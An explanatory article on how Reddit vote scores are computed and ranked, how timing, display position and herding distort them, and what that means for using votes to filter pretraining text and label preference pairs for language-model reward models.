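# Reddit votes as a filter and preference signal for language-model training data

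## What a Reddit score is and how training data uses it

Reddit is a discussion website, launched in 2005, whose registered users vote one another's posts and comments up or down. Since 2019, people who assemble training data for language models, the systems behind chatbots, have used those votes to decide which text a model should learn from and which of two answers it should prefer. In the draft prospectus for its 2024 share offering, Reddit reported over one billion posts and over 16 billion comments up to the end of 2023, far more than any team of paid annotators could read. Whether the votes are suitable for these uses depends first on what the number next to a post or comment measures.

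### Posts, comments and votes

Reddit is divided into topic communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/", such as r/askculinary for cooking questions, r/philosophy and r/NBA. Each has its own rules and volunteer moderators. According to the prospectus, Reddit had more than 100,000 active subreddits, over 500 of which had at least a million subscribers. Users follow subreddits, not other users. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of research on the site, treats this as the main difference between Reddit and Facebook or Twitter. Readers therefore find a post mostly through its subreddit and its rank there.

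A link post consists of a title and the address of a page elsewhere on the web. A text post, or self-post, contains something the user wrote, often a question. Comments under a post form a tree, in which top-level comments reply to the post and the rest reply to other comments. Link posts interest dataset builders because they point to web pages that could be used as training text. Text posts interest them because a post with its top-level comments resembles a question with several answers.

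Each registered user can give a post or comment one upvote or one downvote, anonymously. The score is

score = 1 + upvotes − downvotes

in the definition that Stanford researchers give in the documentation of their Reddit dataset. The 1 is there because every post and comment starts with one upvote. Some descriptions leave it out. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes a score of 8, where Stanford's definition gives 9. At large scores nobody would notice, but at small ones the difference counts: a score of 3 takes only two more upvotes than downvotes from other people. The same introduction describes an upvote as a sign that the user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it, which are already two different things. It adds that some subreddits disable downvotes, so a score there cannot register disapproval at all.

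People use "karma" for two different numbers. Strictly, it is the running total of votes that a user's posts and comments have received. KQED described it in this sense when Reddit sorted users into priority tiers for its share offering. The columnist Lee (2024), in *Reddit's biggest risk is its reliance on unpredictable users*, compared the 200,000 karma needed for first access with the 19,000 he had earned in 11 years. Loosely, karma means the score of a single post, and Medvedev and colleagues use it that way. Radford, Wu and colleagues do too in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the WebText dataset. They kept links with "at least 3 karma", which refers to the link's score, not the poster's total.

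A score doesn't show how many people voted. A post with 40 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 41, and so does a post with 140 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Their upvote ratios, the share of votes that were upvotes, are 1.00 and 0.58. The total number of votes can be estimated as s / (2r − 1), where s is upvotes minus downvotes and r is the ratio, so a net 40 at a ratio of 0.75 means 80 votes, 60 up and 20 down. Near an even split, rounding in the ratio makes the estimate useless. With a net of 40, a ratio of 0.52 implies 1,000 votes and a ratio of 0.51 implies 2,000. Stanford's data also include the ratio only for posts, so comments have just a score.

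For years Reddit altered the vote counts it displayed, a practice known as vote fuzzing, so that spammers could not see exactly what their fake votes had achieved. Reddit later replaced the separate up and down counts with a "% like it" figure. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* covers this change and quotes a complaint about the "false negativity" of fake downvotes. In December 2016, according to The Verge's *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016), Reddit dropped old rules that masked post scores and recalculated the scores of older posts, many of which were expected to rise. Copies of Reddit's archive collected before and after that month can therefore hold different scores for the same post. A dataset's documentation should state when its builders collected the scores as well as when the posts were made.

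### How votes set the display order

Votes also decide what readers see, and Reddit used to publish the code that did this. Several programmers copied out the formulas before the company closed its repositories in 2017. For posts, the order named "hot" adds a term for votes to a term for time:

hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + (t − 1134028003) / 45000

In this formula, s is upvotes minus downvotes, sign(s) is 1, 0 or −1, and t is the time of posting in Unix time, measured in seconds. The long number is a fixed starting point in December 2005. Blender, the 3D-graphics project, has this version in its port of Reddit's code, and *Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) analyses the same version.

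Because of the logarithm, going from 1 net vote to 10 raises a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to stay level with one submitted 12.5 hours later. The MIT group mitodl, which has its own copy of the code, also notes this. Posts drop in the ranking as they age because newer posts start with higher values, not because their own values shrink.

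Miller found that almost the same formula follows from a simple model of a reader. The reader reloads the page at random, on average once every 1/λ seconds. She gains one unit from a new post she likes, loses one from a new post she dislikes, and gets nothing from a post she has already seen. The chance that a post of age a is still new to her is e^(−λa). With U upvotes and D downvotes, a reasonable estimate of the chance that she will like it is (U + 1)/(U + D + 2). Her expected gain then works out to (U − D)/(U + D + 2) × e^(−λa), and its logarithm is

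ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − λa

For a post with more upvotes (U) than downvotes (D), Reddit's "hot" formula amounts to ln(U − D) − λa, where a is the post's age and 1/λ is 19,543 seconds, or 5.43 hours. The formula has no term for the total number of votes. In Miller's view, this omission biases "hot" towards posts that attract a lot of votes, even when a large proportion are negative.

An earlier version of the formula ranked unpopular posts much lower. In the copy by alfg (2012), *Reddit ranking algorithm*, sign(s) multiplies the time term instead of the vote term. The time term was about 4,470 in April 2012, so when a new post's net votes fell below zero, its ranking value dropped from about +4,470 to about −4,470, below every post with net approval. Very few people would have seen it after that.

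Comments have their own order, "best", which Reddit introduced in October 2009. The older "top" order sorts by score, and this favours comments posted early, because readers see those first. The forum Less Wrong gave that reason when it copied the feature, in *New “Best” comment sorting system*. "Best" instead estimates the share of upvotes a comment would get if every reader voted, and then ranks the comment by a cautious version of the estimate, the lower end of a confidence interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927:

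lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The number of votes is n, the observed share of upvotes is p, and z sets the degree of caution. When there are few votes, the interval is wide and its lower bound is low. The xkcd cartoonist Randall Munroe explained the idea in a guest post for Reddit. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes his example, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes.

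With z set to 1.96, the textbook value for a 95% interval, a comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has p = 1, and the formula reduces to n/(n + z²), which is 10/13.84, or 0.72. For a comment with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes, p is 0.75 and n is 80, and the formula gives (0.750 + 0.024 − 0.098)/1.048, or 0.65. The first comment therefore ranks higher, even though its score is 11 and the second's is 41, counting each author's automatic upvote. (Including those upvotes in the formula gives bounds of 0.74 and 0.65, so the order stays the same.) A dataset that treats the higher-scoring comment as the better answer would label this pair the opposite way from Reddit's own ranking.

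The z in Reddit's code was not 1.96. amix (2016), in *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, has 1.281551565545, which corresponds to an 80% interval. An older copy by amix (2013) has 1.0, and in that copy the square root covers the entire numerator, so the result is not Wilson's bound at all. The choice of z can change the order in close cases:

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Lower bound at z = 1.96 | Lower bound at z = 1.2816 |
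| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 20 | 41 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 20 | 21 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

With the textbook value of z, a comment with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes ranks above one with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, but with Reddit's value it ranks below. At any z, Wilson's interval assumes independent votes from a random sample of readers, a condition that a comment thread is unlikely to meet.

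Reddit may well rank content differently now. In *Reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works*, Broderick and Bumas wrote in spring 2024 that the company had released almost nothing about changes to its vote system since 2017. A spokesperson told them that a test of faster-loading feeds altered what people saw, "and therefore what gets ranked higher". Reddit (2026) told investors in February that it was using AI and machine learning to personalize feeds. The published formulas are probably a fair guide to the years behind WebText, whose documented version includes links only up to December 2017. They are less reliable for the later part of Stanford's data, which runs to the end of 2022.

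### Pretraining, preference data and reward models

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus, by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Radford and colleagues write the probability of a text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ as the product of p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) over all positions i, and training adjusts the model to make the corpus more probable. Nobody labels the text as right or wrong at this stage, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, offers far more text than earlier corpora, but Radford and colleagues had the same problem with it as an earlier team, which had found many documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible". Checking a whole web archive by hand would be exceptionally expensive, so researchers are interested in using judgements that people have already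 made for other reasons.

A pretrained model continues text, and an unhelpful answer can be as plausible a continuation as a helpful one. Developers correct for this with preference data, which is made up of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. In a well-known collection from the AI company Anthropic, individual people compared model-written responses. A Reddit thread can supply the same kind of pair, with the text post as the prompt, two top-level comments as the responses, and the votes as the label. The responses then come from humans and the label from a crowd. In both cases, the label shows only that one response was preferred to the other, so the preferred response may still be bad.

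A reward model learns from such pairs to give any response a number, called a reward. Developers usually start from an existing language model and train it to give the preferred response the higher reward. In the standard method, if responses A and B receive rewards r_A and r_B, the modelled probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and training raises this probability for pairs in which A was preferred. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Developers then use the reward model to further train a chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to grade the output of other systems. If the labels consistently favour something other than quality, such as jokes or early posting, the reward model can learn to favour it too.

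### What the uses of votes have in common

WebText and its open copies kept a web page if a Reddit post linking to it had a high enough score. Developers later used pages chosen this way to train quality classifiers, small models that score documents by their similarity to a reference set. These classifiers extended the filter to pages that nobody had posted on Reddit. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset labels one comment as better than another if it has a higher score and was not posted earlier.

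All of them assume that a vote records a judgement of quality. Reddit makes the same claim in its prospectus, which says that voting "curates the quality and relevance of content" and determines how prominent that content is. The effect on prominence weakens the claim about quality, because a comment's score affects who sees it and therefore who can vote on it.

What counts as "quality" also depends on how the votes are used. For WebText, Radford and colleagues treated votes only as a heuristic sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Stanford's researchers intend their label to reflect which response is more helpful, so a popular joke meets the WebText standard but not theirs. WebText also needed votes only to separate pages worth reading from junk, and a crude signal may be good enough for that. Ranking two competent answers to a legal question requires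 a much more precise signal.

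## How timing, ranking and earlier votes change a score

Only people who see a comment can vote on it. A score therefore depends on the comment's exposure, meaning how many people saw it and so could have voted, as well as on its net approval, the share of those people who upvote minus the share who downvote. On average,

net votes = exposure × net approval per viewer

Suppose 1,000 people see an early answer to a question, and its net approval (upvotes minus downvotes, as a share of viewers) is 5%. Its score is 50. A later answer has three times the net approval, 15%, but only 200 people see it, so its score is 30. If all the votes are upvotes and readers decide independently, the early answer finishes ahead about 99 times in 100, so chance has little to do with the result. Doubling both audiences wouldn't change the order either, since the scores would be 100 and 60.

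Dividing an article's votes by its views would correct for exposure, but outsiders see only the votes. An article with five votes may have had 5 viewers or 500, as Stoddard (2015) explains in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*. Even a site's own count of page visits would leave some doubt about how many people saw each article, because articles at the top of a page may get many more views than those at the bottom.

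Three things besides the text commonly raise a score, and people often confuse them. An early comment is available for longer, so more visitors find it in the thread. More of those visitors read a comment if it is near the top of the page. Availability and position both affect exposure. A visible score can also influence the next person's vote, which is called herding. Herding changes approval, and sometimes exposure too, if a high score persuades people to open a link they would otherwise have skipped. In a real thread, these effects combine when an early comment collects the first votes, which move it up the page and raise the score that later visitors see. Each effect needs a different remedy. For example, comparing only comments posted close together removes most of the difference in availability but does not address herding.

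### Herding

Good comments attract upvotes, and a high score might too, but watching votes accumulate can't show which is responsible. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes the visible score at random and leaves the comment alone. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports such an experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. It ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers gave some comments an initial upvote, gave others an initial downvote, and left a control group untouched.

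When researchers gave a comment an initial upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to upvote it than if they had done nothing. This increase is relative, so a 5% chance of an upvote would become 6.6%. The effect accumulated, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. An initial downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

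Part of the increase came from people voting more often on comments with an altered rating. Taylor (2013) writes in his summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that his team found little sign that an upvote brought in only the more positive voters. The share of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least some of them had changed their opinion. Positive herding also depended on the subject, appearing in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun" and general news. In a dataset that pools many subreddits, the amount of herding probably varies between them.

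An earlier experiment with music shows how much herding can change the final ranking. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

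In their first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each participant, so download counts didn't affect a song's position. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, visible counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which is consistent with position adding to herding, although the change from a grid to a column may explain some of the difference. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking and showed it to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

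Stoddard mentions a later analysis of the music data by Krumme and colleagues, who found that the counts affected which songs people chose to listen to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Herding in the music market thus worked through exposure, whereas Muchnik and colleagues found that it also changed opinions. Both effects are possible on Reddit. People can see a link post's score before they open the link, as with the songs, while a comment's score appears next to its text.

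### Display position

Comments on the site that Muchnik and colleagues used appeared in order of time, so an extra vote didn't move a comment. On Reddit, a vote can also change the position of a post or comment. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added random votes on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

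The experiment covered 93,019 posts. On average, posts given an extra upvote finished with scores 11.02% higher than the control group, and posts given an extra downvote finished 5.15% lower. An upvoted post was also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, though this estimate must rest on a small number of posts, because at least half of all posts finished at 2 or less. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain mainly to visibility. This is plausible because, under Reddit's "hot" formula, going from one net vote to two lifts a post as much as being submitted 3.8 hours later. But the added vote changed both the post's visible score and its position, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 11% gain came from each.

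Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on comments, choosing the newest comment under a post that was quickly gaining votes. An added upvote had no significant effect on the average final score, and an added downvote lowered it by 37.4%, nearly the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues had found. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments of a long thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that a single downvote was sometimes enough to push a comment out of sight. They could not check this because they had not recorded the comments' positions.

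The comment figures need more caution than the post figures. If all three treatments were equally likely, 96,486 comments should have split into groups of about 32,000, give or take a few hundred. The actual groups contain 35,704 upvoted, 31,830 downvoted and 28,952 untreated comments. Something other than equal random assignment affected who ended up where, and it may have affected the scores too. (The total of 128,316 in the paper's introduction is what one gets by counting the downvoted comments twice.)

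Stoddard provides clearer evidence on position from Hacker News, a site for technology links that works much like Reddit but has no downvotes for articles. He selected articles that entered the site's main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether these equally popular articles landed on the first page or a later one depended on how strong the competition was at the time. Articles that started on the first page had a median final score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Few people look at the second page, so articles that started there or later had little chance of collecting votes.

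For Reddit, Stoddard recorded the top 500 posts in several large subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. He then fitted a model of the votes that an article receives in each interval:

expected votes = exp(position effect + article quality + b₁ × age + b₂ × log(current score))

This is a more detailed form of the exposure model, because adding terms inside the exponential multiplies their effects. The position effect represents relative exposure, and the quality term represents how readily viewers vote. The constant b₁ accounts for articles becoming less interesting with age, and b₂ accounts for herding. For Reddit, Stoddard also multiplies by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes. An article's text stays the same as it moves down the page, which helps to isolate the effect of position. In every subreddit he studied, the estimated rate of views fell roughly exponentially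 with position. Hacker News also had a sharp drop between positions 30 and 31, where the first page ends.

### Popular links that failed the first time

A new post's early score depends on very few viewers. A link that 15% of viewers would upvote has a 20% chance of getting no upvotes from the first ten people who see it, and by then newer submissions may have pushed it down the list.

Eric Gilbert's students at Georgia Tech complained that links they had posted without success became popular when somebody else posted them, so he studied how often this happens. According to Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013), 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page had already been posted at least once by a different user. In *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, Olson (2015) points out that Gilbert studied only r/pics, an image subreddit, and reports that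 most posts across Reddit also go unnoticed.

Gilbert's 52% is the share of eventually successful links that failed the first time, which is different from the chance that a submission of a good link fails. Suppose each submission of a good link succeeds with probability p, and somebody tries again after each failure with probability r. Among the links that eventually succeed, the share that failed the first time is then (1 − p) × r. If somebody always tries again, a share of 52% means that 52% of submissions fail. If somebody tries again only 80% of the time, 65% fail. On these assumptions, the failure rate is at least 52%, because Gilbert's count leaves out good links that nobody reposted after they failed.

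The second attempt may also have been better. Gilbert considered whether later posters wrote more appealing titles. Most reposts had a new title, but most also kept a majority of the original title's words, so he concluded that if titles explain much of the result, they must do so subtly. In any case, a score applies to one submission at one time, under one title and in one subreddit. Medvedev and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec of images that users had submitted an average of about eight times each. An image was generally unlikely to do well when somebody reposted it to the same subreddit.

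Some good links that fail at first succeed when people repost them. Stoddard examined 61,110 YouTube videos from 2012 that users had posted to r/videos, 11,297 of them more than once. He counted a submission as popular if it scored 23 or more, which put it in the top 10%. Among the videos that became popular, 59% of those with over a million YouTube views did so on their first submission, compared with 76% of those with fewer views. He suspects this is because people repost well-known videos more often, which gives them more chances. Taking the best score across all submissions of a link would therefore recover many of the good links that failed once, but it would help already famous material more than obscure material of the same quality.

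### Why early comments score higher

According to Medvedev and colleagues, researchers who predicted scores in three subreddits found that high-scoring comments tend to appear early in a discussion and low-scoring ones late. Early comments may score higher only because they are available to voters for longer. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, using 96,123 posts from 11 subreddits where people ask for help with mental health problems. Each post had at least ten direct replies, and there were about 3.16 million replies in total.

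For each post, Ye and colleagues simulated votes arriving evenly over time, with each vote going at random to one of the comments that existed by then. Early comments got more votes in the simulation because they were there for more of the voting. In the real data, the first 30% of comments got an even larger share of the votes, so being available for longer doesn't explain their whole advantage. Ye and colleagues think that early comments also get a higher position, which attracts more votes that keep those comments there.

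Higher quality is unlikely to explain why early comments collected more votes. Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 rate every comment from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy and practical suggestions. Comments from the first half hour received lower ratings than those from the next half hour, and average ratings changed little after the first hour.

The assumption that votes arrive evenly is doubtful, because most visitors to a thread may come in its first few hours. Over 24 hours of even traffic, a comment posted at the start of a thread gets 1.14 times the exposure of one posted three hours later, which misses an eighth of the visitors. If 60% of the visitors come in the first three hours, the ratio rises to 2.5, even without any effect from position or herding. This could account for some of the excess that Ye and colleagues found. Their result rules out hours of availability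 as the full explanation, but not the number of visitors during those hours.

### Data that can separate the three effects

A typical archive of Reddit contains each comment's posting time and its score on the day of collection. Nobody can separate availability, position and herding with that alone, because all three predict that early comments will have higher scores. The studies above used other kinds of data or took control of the votes:

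| Source of evidence | Availability | Position | Herding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchnik and colleagues: random votes, comments in time order | Equal | Unaffected by the added vote | Measured |
| Salganik and colleagues: visible counts, random order | Equal | Randomized | Measured |
| Salganik and colleagues: visible counts, sorted by downloads | Equal | Combined with herding | Combined with position |
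| Glenski and Weninger: random votes on Reddit posts | Equal | Combined with herding | Combined with position |
| Stoddard: votes and positions every ten minutes | Estimated through position and age | Estimated | Partly estimated |
| Ye and colleagues: final votes and posting times | Simulated | Not measured | Not measured |

Repeated snapshots are the most practical option for someone who can't add votes to a live site. They show the same post at different positions, and posts with different scores at similar positions, but they separate position from herding only imperfectly because posts with high scores usually also rank high. When Stoddard included the current score in his model for r/news and r/pics, the estimates implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. An effect of position had been wrongly attributed to the score, so he dropped the score term for those two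 subreddits. In the other three subreddits and on Hacker News, adding the score to a model that already had position and age raised the share of variation it could predict by 1 to 7 percentage points. That contribution is modest, but the position estimates may include some of the effect of herding.

Since 2013, Reddit moderators have been able to hide comment scores for up to a day after posting, while votes still determine the order. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 68 matched software and data-science communities with visible or hidden scores. They expected hidden scores to draw attention away from early comments, but found little to no evidence of this. One possible reason is that position matters more than the visible score. However, they judged attention from the pattern of replies rather than votes, and moderators had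 chosen the setting themselves, so the result is only weak evidence against herding. Communities with hidden scores also had more low-quality and more high-quality contributions, but fewer that took a lot of effort, such as those with blocks of code. The setting may therefore change what people write as well as how they vote.

Availability is the easiest of the three to control. Medvedev and colleagues describe how Hessel and colleagues compared pairs of posts submitted to the same subreddit very close together in time, so that both were available to about the same traffic. One post may still get a lucky first vote and rise above the other, so the method doesn't control for position or herding.

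### How closely scores follow quality

Good material does tend to score higher. Responding to Gilbert's findings, Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." The music experiment partly supports him. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among participants who saw no counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

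Stoddard measured the relationship on real sites. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article were shown to the same number of randomly chosen users, without any sign of others' opinions, and he estimated this from his model. As a check, he fitted a similar model to the eight worlds of the music experiment and used it to predict downloads among participants who saw no download counts. The predictions were too low by a constant factor but otherwise closely matched the real downloads.

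The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.54 in r/worldnews, 0.59 in r/news, 0.63 in r/pics and r/videos, 0.75 in r/todayilearned, and 0.80 on Hacker News. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. Few mediocre articles became top hits, but articles of similar quality often ended up with very different scores.

When scores are used to label one item as better than another, the share of pairs they order correctly is more useful than the rank correlation. If quality and score are jointly normal after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.54 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen articles is better about 69% of the time. A correlation of 0.75 gives about 78%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the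 score, so a chance run of upvotes raises both.

The study also leaves out articles that nobody noticed. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and an article needed at least 3 votes to be included. The median article in the Reddit data had 38 votes. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that readers would like an article, but a low score may only mean that few people saw it. In a preference pair, a comment can be labeled "worse" only because few people saw it.

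The relationship may be much weaker for comments. Ye and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 gave higher ratings to comments with more upvotes, but the correlation between a comment's rank in its thread and its average rating had a magnitude of only 0.08. Under the same normal assumption, the higher-ranked of two comments would be better about 53% of the time. The top-ranked comment in a thread averaged 5.63 out of 10, slightly below the average of 5.74 for the top three. Part of this dip came from ties, because Reddit places the earlier of two tied comments first. When Ye and colleagues broke ties at random, the top tenth of comments had better ratings than the next tenth.

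The best-rated comment in each thread averaged 7.83, or 39% more than the top-ranked one, but this overstates the advantage of choosing by rating, since the same ratings were used to choose the comment and to grade it. The correlation of 0.08 is also not directly comparable with Stoddard's figures. Stoddard measures quality by how Reddit users would vote under fair conditions, whereas Ye and colleagues used a language model's ratings of how supportive and useful a reply is. Position and timing may explain some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.54, and the rest may come from voters in those threads wanting something that the seven criteria leave out.

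## What Reddit voters reward

To find out what voters like, researchers have to compare texts that had similar exposure. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech and colleagues (2015) trained a program to rank comments by score from features of their language, using comments posted in the same discussion within a limited time window. This keeps the topic the same and removes most of the early-comment advantage, but not the effects of position or herding. Horne and colleagues (2017) report in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* that the program picked the top comment only 26.6% of the time, averaged over six subreddits. The kinds of language that mattered differed between subreddits.

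A program that misses the top comment nearly three times in four may have features too crude to capture what readers like, or wording may matter less than luck and position. Later work with far more data suggests that a few properties of a text have a sizeable effect on its score, while most have very little.

### Wording and scores in 11 million posts

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) used 11 million posts (not comments) from May to September 2020. The posts came from the 100 subreddits whose users had given the most Reddit gold, a paid award that Reddit dropped in 2023. A post counted as highly upvoted if its score was in the top 25% for its subreddit and month. For each one, the researchers drew three comparison posts with scores in the bottom half from the same subreddit and day, leaving out posts in between. This gave them about 813,000 posts.

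Well-known authors may both write differently and get more votes. To control for this, the researchers recorded each author's account age, as well as their posting rate, average score, awards and removals by moderators during a two-week period before the main sample. In each subreddit, a model used this history to estimate a post's chance of a high score without using its text. The researchers then compared posts with similar estimates and adjusted for the day and hour of posting.

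They measured over 100 features of the text, including reading ease, the share of sentences ending in a question mark, sentiment, politeness, toxicity, topics, and the share of words in each category of LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words by psychological meaning. They also converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and extracted the ten main directions in which posts differed.

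Each result is the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. The sample has one highly upvoted post for every three others, so a typical post has a 25% chance of being highly upvoted. The last column below applies each odds ratio to that baseline.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, from 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad discussion prompt instead of a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
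| Reading ease | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Adverbs ("very", "really") | 1.05 | 25.9% |
| Positive emotion words | 1.04 | 25.7% |
| Comparisons ("greater", "best") | 1.03 | 25.6% |
| Words of assent ("agree", "OK") | 1.02 | 25.4% |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Conjunctions ("and", "whereas") | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |

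Three features stand out, and two of them are closely related because requests for help contain many questions. The others are statistically significant mainly because the sample is so large. The label "broad discussion prompt" is an interpretation that the researchers reached by reading the 30 posts at each end of that direction, and GPT-5 produced the same interpretation. Neither overall sentiment nor any topic had a significant effect. Users with accounts less than 90 days old had 6% lower odds of a high score, but they gained more from readable writing, with an odds ratio of 1.65.

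Goyal and colleagues call these effects causal, assuming that no factor they left out affects both the wording and the score. But their features ignore images, which probably determine many votes in subreddits such as r/PrequelMemes. They calculate that to remove the main effects, a hidden factor would have to be somewhat stronger than the strongest one they measured, which seems quite possible in image subreddits. The odds ratios also include any amplification by Reddit's ranking, so they probably overstate the effect on any one reader.

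A model that used all these features rated a randomly chosen high-scoring post above a randomly chosen comparison post 65% of the time (a measure called AUC), where guessing would give 50%. A simpler model that rated posts only on supportiveness, agreeableness and politeness reached 57%. The comparison leaves out posts with middling scores, so ordinary pairs of posts would be harder to order.

### Recognizing approval in comments

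Preference datasets consist of comments, and a good comment differs from a good post. An answer, for instance, has no reason to prompt broad discussion. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can tell which comments a subreddit approves of. They collected up to 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits in gaming, science, questions and answers, advice and politics, 75,000 in total, from May 2016 to February 2017. Half had scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. The other half came from the bottom 70% according to the main text, but from the bottom 30% according to an appendix.

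| Method | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Rating the least toxic comments highest | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, given the comment and a description of the subreddit | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, given the same | 0.58 |
| DialogRPT, a model trained earlier on scores from across Reddit | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, also given the parent comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small language model trained on these subreddits | 0.65 |
| The same model, also given the parent comment | 0.71 |
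| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |

In their simplest setup, the general-purpose chatbots GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had voted into the top 5%. Asking them to reason step by step didn't improve the AUC. Both are now old, and newer models may do better. But the small Gemma model beat both after training on examples, so the chatbots probably lacked knowledge of each community's tastes more than general ability.

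The labels in this test come from raw scores with no correction for exposure, so a perfect result is unlikely. ModernBERT's AUC rose to 0.79 when the test used the top 1% of comments instead of the top 5%, which suggests that the text of extremely popular comments is more distinctive.

In *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, Fang and colleagues (2016) used a comment's text, its timing and the replies around it to predict its score. According to Medvedev and colleagues, the study found that high-scoring comments were harder to predict than low-scoring ones. High-scoring comments also had at least as many direct replies as levels of conversation below them, while comments with low or medium scores more often led to a long exchange between a few people. These replies arrive after the comment, so the pattern can't have caused the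 first votes, but it shows that a comment can draw a lot of conversation without much approval.

In a study of 11 popular subreddits in 2013, Horne and colleagues found that relevant and novel comments scored higher. Stale memes did not raise scores, and neither did an author's record of popular comments.

### Humour

Medvedev and colleagues describe a model by Zayats and Ostendorf that predicted comment scores in three subreddits from timing, reply structure and wording. Jokes and funny comments tended to score higher than the model predicted. Since the model accounted for timing, early posting is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

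*What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024) reports that r/ProgrammerHumor posts that human labellers matched to an established theory of humour scored much higher than posts they did not understand or took for spam. But the statistical model explained only 6% of the variation in scores, even with the number of comments included, so a recognizable joke is far from guaranteed to get votes.

Serious subreddits reward humour too. In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) compared approval of humorous comments in r/askscience, r/asksciencediscussion and r/shittyaskscience, a parody of the first. The preference for humour was strongest in r/askscience. They suggest that funny comments that also follow that subreddit's strict rules are usually good. Moderators delete much of what breaks the rules, so the remaining jokes are not a representative sample of those posted. An r/askscience answer may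 therefore score highly because it is both correct and funny, and the score doesn't show how much each quality contributed. None of these studies measures how many points a joke adds at equal exposure.

### Disagreement and agreement with the group

The available data mostly suggest that voters do not favor contrarian or corrective replies, although moderators and regular users of discussion sites often remark, anecdotally, that such replies rise to the top. Controversial comments, meaning those that set off a wide discussion, scored lower than Zayats and Ostendorf's model predicted. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) also lists a "non-conforming viewpoint" among the reasons for downvotes, along with being off-topic, breaking local norms and low effort.

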